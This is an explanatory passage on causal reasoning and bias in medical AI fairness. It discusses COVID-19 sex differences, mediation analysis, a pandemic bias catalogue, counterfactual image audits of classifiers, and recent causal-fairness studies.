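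The patient with the best prognosis may not be the one who benefits most from treatment. Suppose one patient has a 20% chance of survival without a ventilator and 50% with it, while another has 60% without and 70% with. The second has the better prognosis, but the first gains three times as much from the ventilator. According to Kent and colleagues, models based on mortality risk and life expectancy would presumably favour women over men with COVID-19. The higher mortality risk that gives men priority for monitoring could therefore lower their priority for a ventilator.

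Kent and colleagues also consider it "almost impossible" to forecast benefit reliably from non-randomised data. This supports the conclusion that hospitals need causal knowledge. However, the scenarios concern what makes people ill, whereas a doctor with one free ventilator mainly needs to know how it will affect each patient.

### From drawn graphs to estimates

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues state that they drew the graphs to illustrate the scenarios and did not derive them from data with formal methods. The scenarios can show that the cause matters, but not which one applied during the pandemic.

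The preprint cites *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020), which quantified causal paths, though between countries and not between the sexes. The paper compared 44,672 cases in China with 8,026 in Italy, as reported in February and early March 2020. The case fatality rate was 2.3% in China and 4.4% in Italy, yet Italy had the lower rate in every age group in which anyone had died. Among people in their seventies, for example, it was 6.4% in Italy and 8.0% in China. Italy's overall rate was higher because about 41% of its patients were 70 or older, compared with 12% of China's. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

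In the graph that von Kügelgen and colleagues assumed, country affects death both directly and through the age of the patients, so age is a mediator. They estimated three effects of switching from China to Italy:

- The total effect is the difference between the overall rates, or +2.2 percentage points.
- The direct effect keeps China's mix of ages but uses Italy's fatality rate for each age. It is −0.8 points.
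- The indirect effect keeps China's fatality rates but uses Italy's mix of ages. It is +3.3 points.

If P(a) is the share of patients in age group a, and r(a) is their fatality rate, the last two are:

direct effect = Σ P_China(a) × [r_Italy(a) − r_China(a)]

indirect effect = Σ [P_Italy(a) − P_China(a)] × r_China(a)

They add up to 2.5 points rather than 2.2 because the two changes interact. Italy had more old patients but lower fatality rates at those ages. The direct effect became positive in mid-March, around the time of reports that hospitals in northern Italy were close to collapse.

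The same method works for sex and smoking. In the smoking scenario, the indirect effect is (40% − 10%) × (20% − 5%) = 4.5 points, which is the whole gap between men and women, and the direct effect is zero. In the hormone scenario, the whole gap would appear as a direct effect of sex if nobody measured hormones. A direct effect is one that doesn't pass through any mediator in the analysis, so it isn't evidence of biology or of prejudice.

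These estimates also depend on assumptions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues, too, assumed their graph and that there were no hidden common causes, and they warn that their data include only people who tested positive. Testing could also distort a comparison of the sexes, since Auderset and colleagues report that in many places men were tested less often than women. Suppose a tenth of infected people of each sex fall severely ill, but tests detect every infected woman and only half of the infected men, including all the severely ill men. The recorded rates of severe illness would be 20% for men and 10% for women, as in the hormone scenario, even though sex makes no difference to the disease.

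Even small unmeasured influences can change the result of a causal analysis. *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* includes a mediation analysis of Dutch health records that estimates the indirect effect of migration background on hospital admission through socioeconomic status. The estimated effect disappeared if unmeasured factors created a correlation of 0.1 between socioeconomic status and hospital admission.

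### Would better records be enough?

In the smoking scenario, better records would solve the problem without a causal graph. If hospitals recorded smoking, an ordinary prediction model could learn that smokers are at higher risk and that sex does not improve the prediction. Bauer likewise recommends measuring the relevant variable instead of a proxy. Her main example is uterine cancer. For decades, researchers calculated its incidence among all women, including those who had had their uterus removed. Excluding those women raised the estimates by 30% to 100% across US states. This correction did not require a graph, but it did require the basic causal knowledge that a woman without a uterus cannot get the disease.

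The choice of variable isn't always so obvious. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe a healthcare algorithm that used patients' past spending as a proxy for their medical needs. Black patients had spent less, so the algorithm was less likely to select them for extra care when they needed it. Even accurate and complete spending data would not have prevented this mistake.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that, even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving, no criterion based only on the statistical data can always determine whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination. This is because two different causal graphs can produce the same data. The proof relies on special cases in which variables are independent in the data although the causal graph doesn't imply it. They acknowledge that the data are sufficient under certain standard conditions, but argue that the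 special cases arise naturally when people design predictors.

Better records would therefore solve much of the problem, but someone still has to decide what to record and how to use it. A few sound causal judgements may be enough to make those decisions. A complete causal graph is much harder to obtain, and *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that "no unresolved discrimination" requires a valid graph, which limits its use in practice.

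### Is sex the kind of thing that can be a cause?

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a more radical objection. Causal graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that one can change one arrow without changing the others. A graph of the Berkeley admissions with an arrow from sex to choice of department treats sex as a trait that exists on its own and then produces the choice. But they argue that sex, as a social status, partly *consists of* such patterns. The perception of mathematics as a male subject, for example, is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society.

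Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this with being Catholic. It would be odd to estimate the effect of Catholicism while holding belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass constant, since these help make Catholicism what it is. Individual Catholics can skip Mass, but if all of them went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would mean something else. The two authors propose diagrams of what makes up a social category, so people can debate which practices wrong its members.

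One reply is to split sex into several variables. Bauer recommends giving each relevant dimension, such as hormones or gender role, its own node in the graph, so that one can affect another. Kilbertus and colleagues concede that interventions on gender or race are "notoriously difficult to conceptualize", and they make the related suggestion of studying proxies such as a person's name, which an experimenter can change on an application form.

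These replies work better for some of the scenarios than for others. Doctors can measure hormones and alter them with drugs, and people can stop smoking. Exposure is harder, because in a society that expects women to stay at home, staying at home is arguably part of what being a woman means. The hospital can avoid this problem because it only has to know whether exposure makes the disease worse after infection, which doesn't require imagining anyone with a different sex. The problem remains for researchers who want to say how much of the gap in deaths is due to sex itself. Even with separate nodes, Bauer would rarely expect pure effects of one dimension, because social life and the body shape each other.

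## Finding and reducing bias in practice

Researchers can check their data for known kinds of error without drawing a causal graph. In their 2021 preprint, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues offer a checklist for this, the Bias Catalog for Pandemics, and ten recommendations.

### The Bias Catalog for Pandemics

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues started from 50 biases in the Oxford Catalogue of Bias, an online reference work on errors in health research. They kept the 38 they considered relevant to sex, gender and COVID-19 or to pandemics generally, and sorted them into six families:

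- Sampling biases affect who gets into the data. For example, people who volunteer for a vaccine trial may be younger and poorer than the population.
- Diagnostic biases come from the tests, which may differ in accuracy from one hospital to the next.
- Interpretation biases distort what researchers make of their results, as when they put a favourable spin on a weak finding.
- Prior belief biases come from expectations. A doctor who thinks a disease unlikely may not test for it.
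- Research aspiration biases come from the incentives of science, such as journals' preference for positive results.
- Timing biases include errors about when a disease began. A test taken too soon after infection comes back negative.

Each bias is marked "must test" or "should test", an idea borrowed from a method software engineers use to rank tasks. The ranking depends on five criteria: how often the bias occurs, how widespread it is, how much it affects results, how early it enters the data processing, and how easy it is to check for. Early errors matter more because they spread to every later step.

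The preprint doesn't score any bias on these criteria, so readers can't see how the group reached its rankings. Surprisingly, the group ranked every timing bias as only a "should test", including chronological bias, which arises when people who enter a study early face different risks from those who enter late. Yet in New York State, most of the gap between men's and women's deaths arose in the first seven weeks.

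The preprint's tables contain 42 biases, 11 of them marked "must test", but the appendix defines only 38. It therefore gives no preventive steps for two of the "must test" biases, information bias and differential reference bias.

### Three entries from the catalogue

Diagnostic access bias arises when some people can get tested more easily than others. Health workers, for instance, take routine tests, so their mild infections are more likely to appear in the records. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues note that access to COVID-19 tests varied with culture, income and profession, and that the bias could run in opposite directions in different countries.

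Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women catch the virus, and 10 of each die. Tests find 250 of the infected men and 500 of the infected women, including everyone who dies. The case fatality rate is then 10 ÷ 250 = 4% for men and 10 ÷ 500 = 2% for women. Men seem twice as likely to die, although the true risk is 1% for both.

The appendix recommends identifying the factors that affect access and then running a sensitivity analysis, which means checking how much the result changes under different assumptions. If the records include every death, the calculation is simple:

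observed ratio = true ratio × (share of infected women found ÷ share of infected men found)

In the example, this is 1 × (50% ÷ 25%) = 2. The early Chinese fatality rates of 2.8% and 1.7% have a ratio of 1.65, so unequal testing could explain the whole gap only if tests found infected women 1.65 times as often as infected men. An analyst can then ask whether that is plausible. The entry on ascertainment bias, a closely related error, suggests testing a random sample of the population, which is a more direct remedy.

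Diagnostic suspicion bias arises when the beliefs of patients or doctors affect who gets a test, when, and with what result. In the preprint's example, women in a lower-income country stay at home, so nobody suspects that they have COVID-19, even if a man in the household has infected them. To prevent this bias, researchers can enroll every eligible patient who arrives (consecutive recruitment), assess them all in the same way, and consider how doctors made the diagnoses in older records. Consecutive recruitment stops doctors from picking the patients they expect to be ill, but it would still miss the women in the example because they never arrive.

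The entry on confounding bias cites the group's own data on smoking and deaths, although smoking is better described as a mediator. The entry's preventive step is a rule of thumb that an association in observational data has to be "dramatic" before researchers can be confident they have ruled out plausible confounders.

The rule has a sound mathematical basis. If two groups face the same risk, a confounder can make one look ten times as likely to die as the other only if the confounder is at least ten times as common in that group. An imbalance that large is hard to overlook. The pooled odds of death from COVID-19 were only about 1.33 times as high for men as for women, and a much smaller imbalance could produce that difference. However, researchers cannot use the rule to confirm a small effect that is real.

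Some of the other preventive steps would cause new problems. For example, the appendix proposes an international citizen ID that tracks people's movements and diagnoses across borders to prevent verification bias, which arises when only some patients get a confirming test. Such an ID would seriously intrude on privacy.

### Ten recommendations

The ten recommendations fall into six groups:

- **Collect more variables.** Researchers should plan to gather additional data that might explain a difference between groups.
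- **Test for biases and disclose them.** They should test at least one bias from each family, report which ones they considered, tested and mitigated, and publish a disclaimer covering the rest. They should also use existing guidelines on pitfalls in data.
- **Choose a fairness condition.** It should suit the study, and model developers should state how much accuracy it costs.
- **Estimate causal effects.** Correlations alone are not enough.
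- **Explain models and keep humans in charge.** People should supervise a model's decisions and be able to understand them.
- **Share data.** Clinicians, epidemiologists and data scientists should agree on a common platform and vocabulary before a study starts.

The advice to test one bias per family fits poorly with the rankings. A team could follow it by testing only six biases, leaving at least five of the eleven ranked "must test" untested.

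Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that demographic parity may not suit medicine, because it forces outcomes to be equal between groups. In the smoking scenario, giving all 500 monitoring places to smokers catches about 100 severe cases. Under demographic parity, 250 places must go to women, but only 100 of the women smoke, so 150 women with a 5% risk take the places of 150 men with a 20% risk, and the hospital catches only about 78 severe cases. In the preprint, they suggest considering causal conditions instead, such as "no unresolved discrimination".

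The preprint recommends causal graphs for estimating causal effects and names several methods for when a randomised experiment is impractical. Matching compares people who are alike in other respects, such as men and women of the same age with the same illnesses. An instrumental variable affects the outcome only by changing the exposure, so it works a little like a coin toss. Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cut-off, such as the minimum age for a vaccine.

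Difference-in-differences compares changes over time between groups. Suppose one region closes its offices, and the gap between male and female deaths falls from 30 to 10 per 100,000. In a similar region that keeps them open, the gap falls from 30 to 25. The estimated effect of closing offices is a narrowing of the gap by 20 − 5 = 15 per 100,000, provided the gaps in the two regions would have changed by the same amount if both had kept their offices open.

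Most of these methods need a change, such as a change in policy, or a cutoff that people can fall just short of, such as an age limit. They can show how office closures or vaccines affected the gap between men and women, but they are much less useful for estimating the effect of sex itself.

### Did anyone test the catalogue?

The preprint reports no test of its priorities. Researchers could test them by planting errors in a data set and seeing whether teams with the catalogue find more of the serious errors than teams without it.

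Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also don't supply the lists of tested and untested biases that they recommend. They do acknowledge that their 61-country analysis lacked data on age and on the number of tests by sex, and that countries counted COVID-19 deaths differently. Part of a list for that analysis might look like this:

| Bias | Status in the 61-country analysis |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic access | Untested, for lack of figures on tests by sex |
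| Confounding | Smoking compared between countries, but no adjustment for age |
| Selection | 122 of the 183 tracked countries left out for lack of complete data |

The appendix treats discarding incomplete data as an example of outcome reporting bias, a "must test", and suggests replacing the missing values with synthetic data. Discarding the incomplete data was probably better here, because synthetic death counts can only repeat the patterns of the countries that reported, and those patterns may not hold in the countries that didn't.

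### Counterfactual images

In later technical work, Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors look for bias in trained image classifiers. *On generating trustworthy counterfactual explanations* (Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for altering inputs so that a model's output changes. A bank could use the same idea to tell a refused applicant that its model would have approved her if her income had been higher. The details here come from a 2022 preprint, *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*.

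The method uses a generative adversarial network, which pairs a generator that makes images with a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. In the experiment on faces, a photo has a list of attributes **a**, such as hair colour, glasses and a smile. The method adds a change **δ**, and the generator redraws the face with attributes **a** + **δ**. The result gets three scores:

- plausibility, or how real the discriminator finds it
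- change intensity, or the size of **δ**
- adversarial power, or how far it moves the output of the classifier under audit

These goals can conflict, since a drastic change may fool the classifier but look fake. An evolutionary search therefore evaluates 5,000 candidates and keeps a candidate only if no other is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

Del Ser and colleagues audited six classifiers. One, trained and tested on 900 celebrity photos, distinguished men from women with 98% accuracy. The researchers altered a photo of the actor Viggo Mortensen, and the versions that moved the classifier furthest towards "female" had long blonde hair. Many of the altered faces also had glasses or a smile. In the training data, men wore glasses more often than women, but most faces with glasses, blonde hair and a smile were women's. The classifier had apparently learned such patterns,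 which its high accuracy did not show.

Another classifier distinguished cathedrals from offices. None of its training photos of cathedrals had a completely overcast sky, and whitening the background could make it misclassify an image. The researchers also tested their explanation, using a classifier of handwritten digits. The method had fooled this classifier with incomplete digits, which were rare in the training data. After the researchers added a class of partly erased digits, the altered images no longer looked like digits, which suggests that incomplete digits no longer fooled the classifier.

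The evidence is limited because Del Ser and colleagues drew only one image per classifier and relied largely on visual inspection. The generator may change other features along with hair colour, and the classifier could be reacting to those instead.

The method contains no causal model of the world. It can show that changing the hair changes the classifier's answer, which is a causal fact about the classifier, but not why blonde hair and being female occurred together in the photos. Similarly, if a bank's model approves an applicant once her recorded occupation is changed, the model is using occupation, but a new job wouldn't necessarily make her more likely to repay.

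The published abstract recommends the approach for settings where labels for attributes or concepts are available. Díaz-Rodríguez helped develop CUBIC, a 2025 method for data without such labels. It uses a vision-language model, which represents images and text as points in the same space. The classifier's decision boundary in that space separates, say, "male" from "female". Adding "with blonde hair" to a general description of a person shifts the description's position. Blonde hair probably influences the classifier if the shift points across the boundary, and probably doesn't if the shift runs parallel to it. Users don't have to guess the bias in advance or find images that the classifier gets wrong. CUBIC measures associations inside a model, so it isn't a causal model of the world either.

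### Causal graphs in recent fairness research

Rūta Binkytė, a co-author of both versions of the COVID-19 study, also co-wrote *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*. In it, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue that fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability each require a model to stay stable under some kind of change. For example, a fair model's decisions should not change with a person's sex, and a robust model should work equally well in a different hospital. A model can become more accurate on the original data by using any correlation that helps prediction, including ones that break these requirements.

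They propose removing only some of the influence that a trait such as sex has on a model's predictions. If a disease is more dangerous for men, a model that ignores everything connected with sex will predict it badly. With a causal graph, developers can keep the path from sex through biology to the disease and block a path that runs through, say, doctors' reluctance to refer women.

Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary statistical methods may be enough when developers have a single requirement and a fixed data set. They think causal reasoning becomes necessary when several requirements must hold at once, and they illustrate this with case studies and a simulation. But a hospital has to work out the causal relationships that researchers can choose when they simulate data.

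Some researchers use algorithms to infer the graph from data, and the choice of algorithm can affect their conclusions about fairness. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares several of these algorithms on the records of heart failure patients. The estimated effect of ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, was 3.59% in the benchmark graph but 2.41% in a graph inferred by one of the algorithms. The graph also determined whether some effects were classed as indirect or spurious, and so whether a difference counted as caused by an attribute such as sex or only correlated with it.

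Poor records make the problem worse. In *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction*, Gou, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 17,857 adult patients in Florida would be hospitalized within a year. Of these patients, 747 were hospitalized. The predictions used 13 variables, mostly about social circumstances. When comparing a patient who was hospitalized with one who wasn't, the best model gave the hospitalized patient the higher risk 67% of the time.

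Gou and colleagues compared two ways of judging which variables mattered for hospitalisation. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the variables behind it, gave high importance to food insecurity and financial constraints. In a causal graph that an algorithm inferred from the data, neither was linked to hospitalisation, while age, race and employment led to it directly. The graph was therefore a useful reminder that a variable can help predict an outcome without causing it.

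However, the graph's arrows are doubtful. The records gave no specific employment status for 95% of patients. Some of the remaining statuses came from clinical notes, and sick people tend to have more notes, which the Bias Catalog calls informed presence bias. The food variable listed every patient as either "nourished" or "unknown", so SHAP may have picked up whether anyone had filled in the form.

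Gou and colleagues analysed fairness without using the graph. They compared how often the model missed patients in each group who later went to hospital, and treated a ratio between groups of 0.8 to 1.25 as fair. The table shows the results by age for three ways of training the model.

| Training data | Missed, under 65 | Missed, 65 and over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.9% | 99.6% | 1.00 |
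| Hospitalised patients duplicated | 64.2% | 42.3% | 1.52 |
| Most other patients removed | 48.2% | 23.2% | 2.08 |

They describe the first version as the most balanced, but in this comparison it missed nearly all the patients who went to hospital. At a cut-off they chose later, it caught 32%. The third version missed far fewer patients in both age groups but fails the fairness test, which a model that never flagged anybody would pass with a perfect ratio of 1.
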